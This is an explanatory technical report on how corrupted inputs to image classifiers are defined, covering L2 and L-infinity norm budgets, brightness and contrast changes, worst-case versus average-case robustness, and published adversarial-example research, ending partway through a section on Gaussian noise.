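# Defining corrupted inputs for image classifiers: L2 and L-infinity distance, and changes in brightness and contrast

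## Images as numbers, and the ways an input can be corrupted

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture with the name of what it shows, chosen from a fixed list. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A classifier is robust if it still gives the right name after something has corrupted the picture, such as grain from the camera sensor, fog, a bad exposure, or an alteration designed to cause a mistake.

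No classifier can handle every corruption, because some, such as turning a picture fully black, leave nothing to recognise. A claim of robustness therefore needs a rule stating which corrupted versions of a picture the classifier must get right. Researchers call this rule a threat model, a term from computer security, though many threat models involve no attacker. The usual rule includes every image within a small numerical distance of a known image, but it can exclude images that people recognise easily. A driver can still recognise a stop sign at dusk, for example, even though a photograph taken then can be numerically far from one taken at noon. Researchers have proposed other rules to cover such cases, and comparing them requires understanding how numbers represent an image.

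### Pixels, labels and training data

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel in a grey image has one number for its brightness, and each pixel in a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers commonly divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) scaled images of handwritten digits this way in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, representing each 28 by 28 grey image as a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Classifiers usually receive its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

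Papers often give the size of a change in 255ths because 1/255, about 0.004, is the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. A change of 8/255 is about 0.03. Values must stay between 0 and 1, so a program that brightens a picture has to set any result above 1 to 1. If it adds 0.2 to two pale patches at 0.90 and 0.95, both end up at 1 and the difference between them is lost.

The classifier is then a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label, the name of a class. This label may differ from the true label, which is normally whatever a person would call the object. Engineers fit the function to a training set, a collection of images with their true labels. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) takes the standard view that the training set is a sample from a training distribution, which gives the probability of every possible pair of image and label.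 Nobody can write down this distribution for photographs, and people know it only through the sample and what they remember about how they collected it.

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark has roughly 52,000 images of 43 types of road sign, and *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) points out that they were collected in Germany by day. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) merges existing datasets and internet sources into a far larger collection, with 454 types of sign and over a million training images. This collection includes images taken in rain, in fog, at night and against backlight. A night photograph of a stop sign is therefore outside the German distribution but fairly ordinary in the newer one. The training data determine whether an input is unusual, but deciding whether it is corrupted requires an original to compare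 it with.

### What kind of change, and how it is chosen

The perturbation, written δ, is the pixel-by-pixel difference between a corrupted image and its original. If x is the original, the corrupted image is x + δ. If a pixel value goes from 0.50 to 0.53, the matching entry of δ is 0.03. For a CIFAR-10 image, δ has 3,072 entries. Any corruption that keeps the image the same size, including fog, has a perturbation, because we can subtract the original from the corrupted image, and δ shows only how the pixel values changed, whatever caused the change.

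A corruption can change every pixel value independently, which allows 3,072 separate choices in a small photograph. It can also apply a single rule to the whole image, with only a setting or two to choose. Adding the same amount to every pixel value changes brightness, and multiplying every value by the same factor changes contrast. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) uses two parameters for brightness and contrast together, one for hue and one for rotation. Arbitrary pixel changes fit the same scheme as a special case, with one parameter for every number in the image.

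The other question is how the particular change gets chosen. An attacker may look for one that makes the classifier err, a random number generator may supply it, or it may simply arise from circumstances. Either kind of change can go with any of these. Take one photograph of a stop sign:

| How the change is chosen | Pixel values change independently | One change to the whole image |
|---|---|---|
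| By an attacker | Someone computes a faint pattern, fitted to this classifier, that turns "stop" into "speed limit" | Someone tries one brightness setting after another until the classifier errs |
| At random | A program adds a separate random number to every value | A program draws one brightness shift and applies it everywhere |
| By circumstance | Poor light leaves grain in the camera's image | Dusk falls, or the camera overexposes the shot |

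How a perturbation is chosen can matter greatly, even when the kind of change stays the same. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared deliberately chosen perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. Chosen perturbations with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel made one small network misread every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Szegedy and colleagues describe the harmful images as lying in small "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They needed an optimisation procedure to find these images.

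Searching for a whole-image change that fools a classifier is much easier, because there are far fewer possible changes to try. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) changed the colours of CIFAR-10 photographs by shifting hue and saturation (colourfulness), each by the same amount for every pixel. VGG16, the network they attacked, labelled 93.6% of the ordinary test images correctly. A single random shift of hue fooled it on a little over 14% of images. When they allowed up to 1,000 random tries per image and stopped at the first one that worked, accuracy fell to 5.7%. This attack uses only repeated random draws, so it somewhat blurs the distinction between random changes and those chosen by an attacker. It also means that a figure for random colour shifts is of little use without the number of draws.

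Attackers can also use light. *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) lists earlier attacks that projected light onto faces to defeat face recognition, or that changed an image's brightness before passing it to the network. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) describes an attack on vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, that searches over simulated light sources. The attack's success rate rose for about 200 rounds of search and then levelled off. This kind of light falls unevenly, so it belongs somewhere between the table's two columns.

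Graffiti is another case in between, since it can change pixels in any way but only on one part of the sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers to look like ordinary vandalism and put them on a real stop sign. The classifier mistook it for the sign they had chosen in advance in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They show a photograph of real graffiti on a stop sign beside their own version, and most people would probably have trouble telling which of the two was computed to fool a classifier.

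Eykholt and colleagues computed the stickers for that attack from photographs at many distances, angles and light levels, and added artificial brightness changes, because a pattern tuned to a single photograph tends to fail in others. Commercial products have proved harder to attack than laboratory classifiers. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain commercial systems but did much worse than expected overall. One likely reason is that many such systems store the locations of signs.

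To study corruptions without an attacker, Temel and colleagues used visual-effects software to add darkening, overexposure, noise, a dirty lens and other faults to road video from Belgium, each at five levels. Their images of stop signs also contain codec errors, which are mistakes in decoding compressed video that displace parts of the picture. Even the mildest level of codec error cut the accuracy of every method they tried by at least 30%. These faults are simulated, and a person chose the five levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, also generate their corruptions by algorithm, but they link each one to an everyday cause. Gaussian noise (random amounts drawn from a bell curve) can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and brightness varies with daylight.

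Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast their own measure, average accuracy over common corruptions, with the popular one, accuracy under the worst small perturbation. They remark that the literature often uses "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably. Their contrast is useful, but the two measures differ in both the kind of change and how it is chosen. The worst-case measure has an attacker choose arbitrary pixel changes, while the average-case measure uses a mixture of changes that arise from circumstance, many of which follow some structure across the image. If a classifier does well on one measure and badly on the other, we can't tell from the two scores alone which of these differences is responsible.

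### Two meanings of "semantic"

Changes in brightness, contrast or colour are often called semantic corruptions, a term that causes confusion. Hosseini and Poovendran use it for images that a person would still take to show the same object, however much the pixel values have changed. Mohapatra and colleagues use it for changes in properties that a person can interpret, such as hue or rotation angle. In this report, a semantic corruption alters a meaningful property of the whole image, such as its brightness, and leaves the object recognisable. This is the usual meaning in work on robustness to such changes. Darkening that makes the stop sign invisible is therefore not a semantic corruption.

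Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, use "semantic" in the opposite sense. They imagine an oracle, such as a human judge, who always gives the true label. A perturbation is semantic if it changes the oracle's label and a "nuisance" if it does not. Dimming the stop sign is therefore a nuisance, while repainting it as a yield sign is semantic. They drew this distinction because they were concerned about classifiers whose outputs stay the same when they should change. They made images that look like entirely different things but produce exactly the same network outputs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

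Research on distribution shift, the mismatch between training data and later inputs, agrees with Jacobsen and colleagues. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines a semantic shift as one where the test images come only from new classes, and a covariate shift as one that changes the images but preserves their labels. A covariate shift alters P(x), the probability of each image, but not P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies brightness and contrast changes as covariate shift. Other papers define semantic shift more loosely. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as any change in how often the labels occur, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* defines it as a change in the relation between input and label. A dimmer stop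 sign is not a semantic shift under any of these definitions. The same dusk photographs can therefore be called a "semantic" corruption in one paper and a non-semantic shift in another.

### Where the research began

An adversarial example is a corrupted input that someone chose deliberately to make a classifier err. The name comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2013 were trying to understand what neural networks learn. They looked for the smallest change that would give an image a label l of their choice:

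minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f is the classifier, m is the number of values in the image, and ‖δ‖₂ is the straight-line length of the perturbation. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts that Szegedy and colleagues expected to see the background or the structure of the object change. The changes were almost invisible, and they found them for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one set of examples, the network AlexNet labelled quite different pictures "ostrich".

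Biggio and colleagues reached a similar result through work on computer security, in a paper that first appeared in 2013. Their main concern was malicious PDF files that evade a detector, but they first showed the method on digits, making a classifier read a "3" as a "7". They framed the problem differently, setting a maximum distance from the original and searching within it for the image the classifier would get wrong with the most confidence. For the digits, the changes across all pixels could total at most 5,000 grey levels, or about six per pixel on average. Such a limit is now called a budget and written ε.

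The basic idea was not new either. Biggio and Roli trace it to work on spam filters in 2004, which showed that a few well-chosen words could get a junk message past a simple classifier. They also object to the belief that an adversarial example must involve the smallest possible change, since a real attacker would rather make the classifier confidently wrong than keep the change minimal. Smallness has remained part of the definition, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy describe the perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case", to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts would not meet that definition, although they were chosen to cause errors and the objects stay recognisable.

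Research on common corruptions, which arise without an attacker, developed largely separately from this. Speech researchers had been testing their systems on noisy recordings since at least 2000. In vision, Hendrycks and Dietterich cite several studies from 2016 and 2017. One found that training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types. Another found that people handled noise and blur better than networks did, even networks trained on those corruptions. A third showed that adding impulse noise to images made Google's commercial image-recognition service fail. Each study used its own corruptions and strengths, which made the results hard to compare. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a standard test with fifteen types of corruption, including changes in brightness and contrast.

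## Robustness as correct classification near known images

The usual definition of robustness starts from one image x with a known true label y. It also needs a distance D, which gives a number for how far apart two images are, and a budget ε, the largest distance that counts. A classifier f is robust at x if

f(x′) = y for every image x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

The distance is normally a norm of the perturbation x′ − x, either L2 (its straight-line length) or L-infinity (the largest change to any single pixel value). Researchers call the set of images within the budget a norm ball. Suppose the image is a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog and the L-infinity budget is 8/255. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lists this budget among the common choices for CIFAR-10. Each of the photograph's 3,072 values can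 independently rise or fall by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, and the classifier must label every resulting image "frog". Each value has up to 17 possible settings, so there are up to 17 to the power 3,072 such images, a number with 3,780 digits.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images at which the classifier is robust:

robust accuracy = Pr over (x, y) of [ f(x′) = y for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

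The ball includes x itself, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call robust accuracy "astuteness" and use "robust" for a classifier whose output stays the same throughout the ball, even if it is wrong. A classifier that labels every image "frog" is perfectly robust in their sense, but its astuteness on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally sized classes, is 10%.

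Since nobody can try every image in the ball, researchers run an attack, a program that searches for an image there that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack succeeds on 35 of those. Its robust accuracy is at most 55%, and a better attack might lower this bound. For some classifiers, researchers can guarantee that a given image will be classified correctly under every allowed change. The share of test images with this guarantee is the certified accuracy, and robust accuracy is at least this high.

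The definition also leads to a way of training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights w to reduce its loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed training on the worst image in each ball instead:

minimise over w: Σₙ max L(f(xₙ + δₙ; w), yₙ), with each maximum taken over ‖δₙ‖ ≤ ε

For each training image xₙ, the inner step looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer step then changes the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The inner step searches by repeatedly making the small pixel change that raises the loss fastest, moving the result back into the norm ball if it has left. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used half clean and half perturbed images and ran 40 rounds of this search during training,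 which makes training far slower than usual. The formula does not require a norm ball, and another threat model would change only the set of images that the inner step searches.

### Near the training data, but outside it

Every image in the ball is close to one that the training distribution could have produced, but the corrupted image itself may be practically impossible under that distribution. For example, in EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, some background pixels have the same value in every image. Stutz and colleagues point out that changing one of these pixels gives an image with zero probability under the training distribution.

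The corrupted frog is near a known image, so it can take that image's label and nobody needs to label it again. A cartoon of a frog has no original photograph to subtract, so it has no perturbation to compare with a budget. The same is true of a frog in an unfamiliar scene. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) lists failures on familiar objects in new contexts, such as an elephant in a living room, as a separate weakness of neural networks. A photograph of a newt is harder still, because CIFAR-10 has no newt class and none of its labels would be right. A classifier could have perfect robust accuracy and still fail in all these cases. A dimmed photograph of the frog does have an original and an obvious label, so it falls outside the ball only if it is too far from the original.

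Stutz and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples stay among natural-looking images. They treat these images as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible pixel grids. For most datasets nobody knows where this surface lies, so they built a dataset called FONTS, in which a program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them at random. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest picture the program could have drawn with the same letter and typeface. It was almost always the original image, which means the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the surface. They found similar results on EMNIST, though there they could only estimate the surface roughly, using each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

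Stutz and colleagues then attacked along the surface, changing settings such as the angle of the letter instead of the pixels. They found mistakes there too, but less easily. For handwriting, they used a learned image generator instead of the drawing program, and one of these changes removed the tail of an "8". As they added training images, the success rate of attacks along the surface fell in step with the ordinary test error. The extra images did little against the usual pixel attacks, except in networks also trained on adversarial examples. They conclude that mistakes on the surface are ordinary failures to generalise. The evidence is strongest for FONTS and weaker for pictures of clothing, where the generator's images were not close enough to real mistakes. They did not test brightness, but a moderately dim photograph probably lies on or near the surface, since cameras often take such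 pictures.

### The assumption that the true label stays the same

The definition requires the classifier to answer y everywhere in the ball, so it assumes that y is correct throughout. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this condition "truth proximity" and stress that it does not always hold.

In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) change a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a change in saturation leave the rose hip recognisable, but the fourth change turns the photograph into an image of another class. Any L-infinity budget that allows the first three changes also allows the fourth, so a classifier that meets the definition must call that image a rose hip too. A budget below 240/255 excludes all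 four. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore doubt that perfect robust accuracy under these norms is desirable. However, their changes are 30 times the size of the common 8/255 budget, so the example is not evidence that labels change within that budget.

The distance between two images with different labels also limits ε, regardless of how anyone would judge the images in between. Suppose the largest difference between matching pixel values in a photograph of a frog and one of a truck is 0.2. Averaging the two pixel by pixel gives an image at an L-infinity distance of 0.1 from each. If ε is 0.1, robustness at the frog requires the label "frog" for the average image, and robustness at the truck requires "truck". The classifier can give only one label, so it can't be robust at both photographs. If ε is 0.09, no image is within ε of both, so there is no conflict. The same argument works for L2,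 and in both cases the conflict arises when ε is at least half the distance between the photographs.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that if the balls around the points in a dataset overlap and form one connected region, no classifier can be robust at every point unless all the points have the same label.

Yang and colleagues measured how close real datasets come to this limit. For each training image they found the nearest training image of another class, using L-infinity distance, and then took the smallest of these distances:

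| Dataset | Typical budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

All four budgets are below the limit, by a factor of 18 for Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes) but only about 1.5 for SVHN. Test images were slightly further from training images of other classes than those training images were from each other. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had similar problems, including three pairs of duplicates. When the same image appears twice with different labels, the distance between the classes is zero, and no classifier can get both copies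 right, even without corruption.

Yang and colleagues also proved that a classifier can have perfect robust accuracy if the classes are well separated. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class that contains the image closest to its input. An uncorrupted frog image is at distance 0 from the frog class and at least 2r from every other class. After a perturbation of size r, it is still at most r from the frog class and at least r from the others, so "frog" can at worst tie. If the perturbation is smaller than r, the frog class is always the closest and the classifier is always right.

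The existence proof does not provide a practical way to train this classifier, because constructing it requires knowing every possible image in each class, and a training set contains only a sample. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), a study of the same separation property, points out that an image can be closer to one from another class than to the available examples of its own. Copying the label of the nearest training image may therefore fail even when the classes are well separated. The robust training methods that Yang and colleagues tested also did much worse on test images than on training images.

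The measurements bear on a dispute about whether robustness must reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial dataset on which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. Stutz and colleagues object that the attacker in that construction may change an image's true label. Yang and colleagues argue that real image datasets don't have the overlap between classes that would make the conflict unavoidable, so the loss of accuracy seen in practice would come from the training methods. But separation between the images in a dataset does not establish that labels are constant in the balls around them. Yang and colleagues allow that some dogs look like cats and say that such pictures mostly don't occur in these clean datasets. An ambiguous picture could still lie inside a ball even if it isn't in the dataset.

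### Which label the answer should match

If the true label can change within the ball, it matters what we compare the classifier's answer with. Write g(x) for the true label of x. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an error. Their difference is easiest to see with a budget so large that someone can repaint a stop sign as a yield sign, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly:

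| Compare f(x′) with | Name of the definition | Classifier now answers "yield" | Classifier still answers "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| its answer to the original, f(x) | prediction change | error | no error |
| the original's true label, g(x) | corrupted instance | error | no error |
| the corrupted image's true label, g(x′) | error region | no error | error |

The prediction change and corrupted instance definitions differ only when the classifier mislabels the original image. If it labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign and does the same for the corrupted version, its prediction hasn't changed, but it still fails to give the original's true label. All three definitions agree when the classifier labels the original correctly and the true label is the same throughout the ball.

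Robust accuracy uses the corrupted-instance comparison, which Gourdeau and colleagues call "constant in the ball". According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), it is the most widely used definition in the theoretical literature. Evaluating it requires only one label per test image, whereas the error-region definition requires the true label of every image in the ball, which nobody has for photographs.

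Under this definition, a perfect classifier can score very poorly. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of inputs made of 0s and 1s, where the true label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Changing any digit changes the true label, so if one digit may be changed, even the rule that defines the true labels has a robust accuracy of zero.

Diochnos and colleagues show that the score can also overstate robustness. Suppose each input is a row of switches, set on or off at random. The true answer is "yes" if four particular switches are on, but a learned rule requires those four and 96 others. Changing the rule's answer takes about 50 flips on average, so the rule looks very robust. Yet at most five flips are always enough to reach an input that it gets wrong, because turning on the four switches makes the true answer "yes" while the rule normally still answers "no". Rows of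 switches are far simpler than photographs, but this kind of failure, where the output stays the same when it should change, worried Jacobsen and colleagues.

Some authors require both a distance limit and an unchanged true label. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), a perturbation is not adversarial if it changes the true label. Muthukumar and colleagues use a similar definition, but their robust accuracy still compares every answer with the original label, and they acknowledge that it measures stability rather than correctness. Borji keeps the condition on the true label and removes the distance limit. His definition covers rotation, blur and other visible changes as long as the object remains the same, but someone then has to decide whether it is the same in each corrupted image.

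### The worst case and the average

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if a single allowed change causes an error. The alternative is to ask how often errors occur. Let C be a set of corruptions, each of which turns an image x into a corrupted image c(x), and give each corruption a probability. The two measures are then:

worst case = Pr over (x, y) of [ f(c(x)) = y for every c in C ]

average case = E over c drawn from C of Pr over (x, y) of [ f(c(x)) = y ]

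Here E is the average over corruptions, weighted by their probabilities. A norm ball fits the scheme if each c adds one allowed perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the second formula for what they call corruption robustness. Their formula for adversarial robustness differs slightly from the first one here. It takes the minimum accuracy over δ, which, read literally, means that all images share one perturbation. In the usual definition, the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image.

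Suppose C contains 1,000 equally likely corruptions, and a classifier misclassifies each test image under exactly one of them. Its average-case accuracy is 99.9%, and its worst-case accuracy is zero. A second classifier is correct under all 1,000 corruptions on 99.9% of test images and wrong under all of them on the rest. Its average-case and worst-case accuracy are both 99.9%. Average-case accuracy is therefore the same for a classifier with a rare weakness on every image and one that fails completely on a few images.

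Which measure is more useful depends on how the corruption is chosen. An attacker who can compute the harmful corruption will use it every time. Even an attacker who draws corruptions at random has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 independent tries. For a car's camera that encounters corruptions by chance, one error in 1,000 may be the relevant figure, provided the probabilities are right. If the harmful corruption is dusk and a quarter of the car's driving is at dusk, average accuracy is 75%. The probabilities may also depend on the image; *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives the example of noise that is stronger in the darker parts of a picture.

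The two measures are easier to compare when both use the same set of changes. Siedel and colleagues drew random perturbations from norm balls, the sets in which attacks normally search. They chose six kinds of random change that are hard to see, including one with an L2 budget of 0.5, which is also common in attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, these changes raised an ordinary network's error rate from 23.2% to about 26.1% on average, a relative increase of 12.4%. Training with random perturbations mostly removed this increase, which was already modest compared with the damage from deliberately chosen perturbations in Szegedy and colleagues' tests, though those tests used different networks and budgets.

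Some measures fall between the two extremes. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the probability that a random perturbation in the norm ball leaves the prediction at a given image unchanged. Robey (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trains classifiers to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them, which takes much less computation than worst-case training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to compromise, because learning to withstand every perturbation can require arbitrarily many more training examples, while learning to withstand most need not require more than ordinary training. Whether a classifier passes depends on what proportion counts as "most". The classifier with one harmful corruption in 1,000 passes on every image if the requirement is 99%, and fails on every image if it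 is 99.95%.

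## What L2 and L-infinity measure, and why they are used

Suppose an image has d pixel values, so that its perturbation δ has the entries δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_d. The two norms are:

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|)

Some authors call L2 and L-infinity distance Euclidean and Chebyshev distance, as in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Both are based on Lp norms. To compute an Lp norm, we raise the size of each change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. Setting p to 2 gives L2. As p grows, the largest change accounts for more of the sum, and the result approaches L-infinity.

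*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists a third common choice, L0, which counts how many pixels have changed by any amount. Papers scale pixel values differently, so the same L-infinity budget can appear as 8, 8/255 or 0.031.

### The shapes of the balls

For an image with only two pixel values, the L2 ball is a disc of radius ε, and the L-infinity ball is a square with sides of length 2ε. With three values they become a solid sphere and a cube, and for a CIFAR-10 photograph they are the 3,072-dimensional versions of these shapes. Within the L-infinity ball, every pixel value can change by up to ε, regardless of changes to the others. The L2 ball limits the sum of the squared changes to ε², so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the rest.

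The two norms are related by an inequality:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞

The L2 norm is at least as large as the L-infinity norm because the sum under its square root includes the square of the largest change. It is at most √d times the L-infinity norm because the sum has d terms and none exceeds that square. The norms are equal when only one value changes, and L2 reaches √d times L-infinity when every value changes by the same amount.

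For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4, which is also the L2 distance between an all-black and an all-white image. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives this as the largest possible L2 distance between images of that size. For an ImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so the L2 and L-infinity distances can differ by much more.

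Here are two changes to a 32 by 32 colour image:

| Change | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | √3 × 1 = 1.73 | 1 |
| Every pixel value changes by 8/255 | √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74 | 0.031 |

The two changes are almost the same size under L2, but the single white pixel is 32 times larger under L-infinity. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows the faint change and rules out the white pixel. An L2 budget allows both or neither, unless it falls between 1.73 and 1.74.

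The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Around each image, the L-infinity budget defines a cube of allowed changes and the L2 budget defines a sphere, and neither contains the other. A single pixel value can change by up to 0.5 within the sphere, compared with 0.031 within the cube. But the cube's corners are at an L2 distance of 1.74 from the centre, and in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of the cube lies well outside the sphere. A point drawn at random from the cube is about 1.0 from the centre, twice the L2 budget. The cube's volume is nearly 700 orders of magnitude larger than the sphere's.

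### The case for L-infinity

Goodfellow and colleagues gave two arguments that helped make L-infinity popular. One is that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences smaller than 1/255, the finest an image file can record. If every entry of δ is smaller than that, the original and the corrupted image should get the same label. This is a condition on the largest entry, which is what L-infinity measures.

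The argument justifies only a very small budget, because any ordinary image file records a change of 8/255, which is eight steps on the file's scale. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 and gave a different reason, that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and people can still read the result. Even a tiny budget can be enough to fool a classifier. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a value by at most 1/255.

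The other argument explains how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "frog" as a weighted sum of the pixel values:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d + b

The perturbation changes this score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the i-th term can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|. An attacker gets this maximum by raising the pixel value by ε if its weight is positive and lowering it by ε if its weight is negative. Under L-infinity the entries don't share a budget, so every term can reach its maximum at the same time:

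largest change in the score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

If the weights have an average size of m, the total is εmd. It grows in proportion to d, the number of pixel values, although the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each pixel value contributes about 0.0003. The total is 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image and 47 for an ImageNet photograph.

Random changes affect the score far less because their contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size and each value moves up or down by ε at random, the score of the CIFAR-10 image typically changes by 0.017, which is 1/55 of the maximum.

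Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method to work. They replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. Their fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, in a single step. With ε = 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier for telling 3s and 7s apart rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Training such a network with random changes of ±ε left its error rate on attacked images at 86.2%, while training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%.

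*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later disputed the assumption that networks are nearly linear around an image. It traced the linear pieces that make up a network's output along the line from an image to its attacked version. The two images lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than lines in random directions did. This contradicts the assumption as stated, but a function with many pieces can still be almost straight if its slope barely changes between them.

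Results in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) suggest that the linear picture is useful but incomplete. The paper reports that at small budgets, the single-step method often does about as well as an attack with many steps. At 8/255, however, its robustly trained CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy against the single-step attack and only 45.8% against a 20-step attack.

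The linear argument shows why an L-infinity budget gives an attacker a lot of power, but it doesn't establish that L-infinity is the right measure of which changes a classifier should ignore.

### The case for L2

Szegedy and colleagues used L2 in the first work on adversarial examples for neural networks. Its main mathematical attraction is that it treats every direction alike. We can rotate the axes of the 3,072-dimensional space in any way and the length of δ stays the same. (This has nothing to do with rotating the picture.)

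Rotating the axes can change the L-infinity norm of a perturbation but not its L2 norm. For example, suppose a perturbation changes one pixel value by 0.1 and leaves a second one alone. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns (0.1, 0) into (0.071, 0.071). The L2 norm is still 0.1, but the L-infinity norm falls to 0.071. Rewriting a grey image as a sum of wave patterns, with suitable scaling, is a rotation of this kind. The L2 distance between two images is therefore the same whether we compare their pixels or the strengths of their waves, while the L-infinity distance may differ.

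L2 also has a simple link to mean squared error, a standard measure of how much a signal has changed:

mean squared error = ‖δ‖₂² / d

*Foolbox* (2017), a software library for attacking classifiers, can measure perturbations by mean squared error or L-infinity. For images of the same size, mean squared error ranks perturbations in the same order as L2.

The formula also shows that an L2 budget, unlike an L-infinity budget, needs to be adjusted for image size. On CIFAR-10, an L2 size of 0.5 corresponds to a typical change (the square root of the mean squared error) of 0.009 per value, or 2.3 levels out of 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values, so the same typical change has an L2 size of 3.5.

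Then there is Gaussian noise. If a camera adds it independently to every value, with standard deviation σ, the probability density of a particular noise pattern is proportional to

exp(−‖δ‖₂² / 2σ²)

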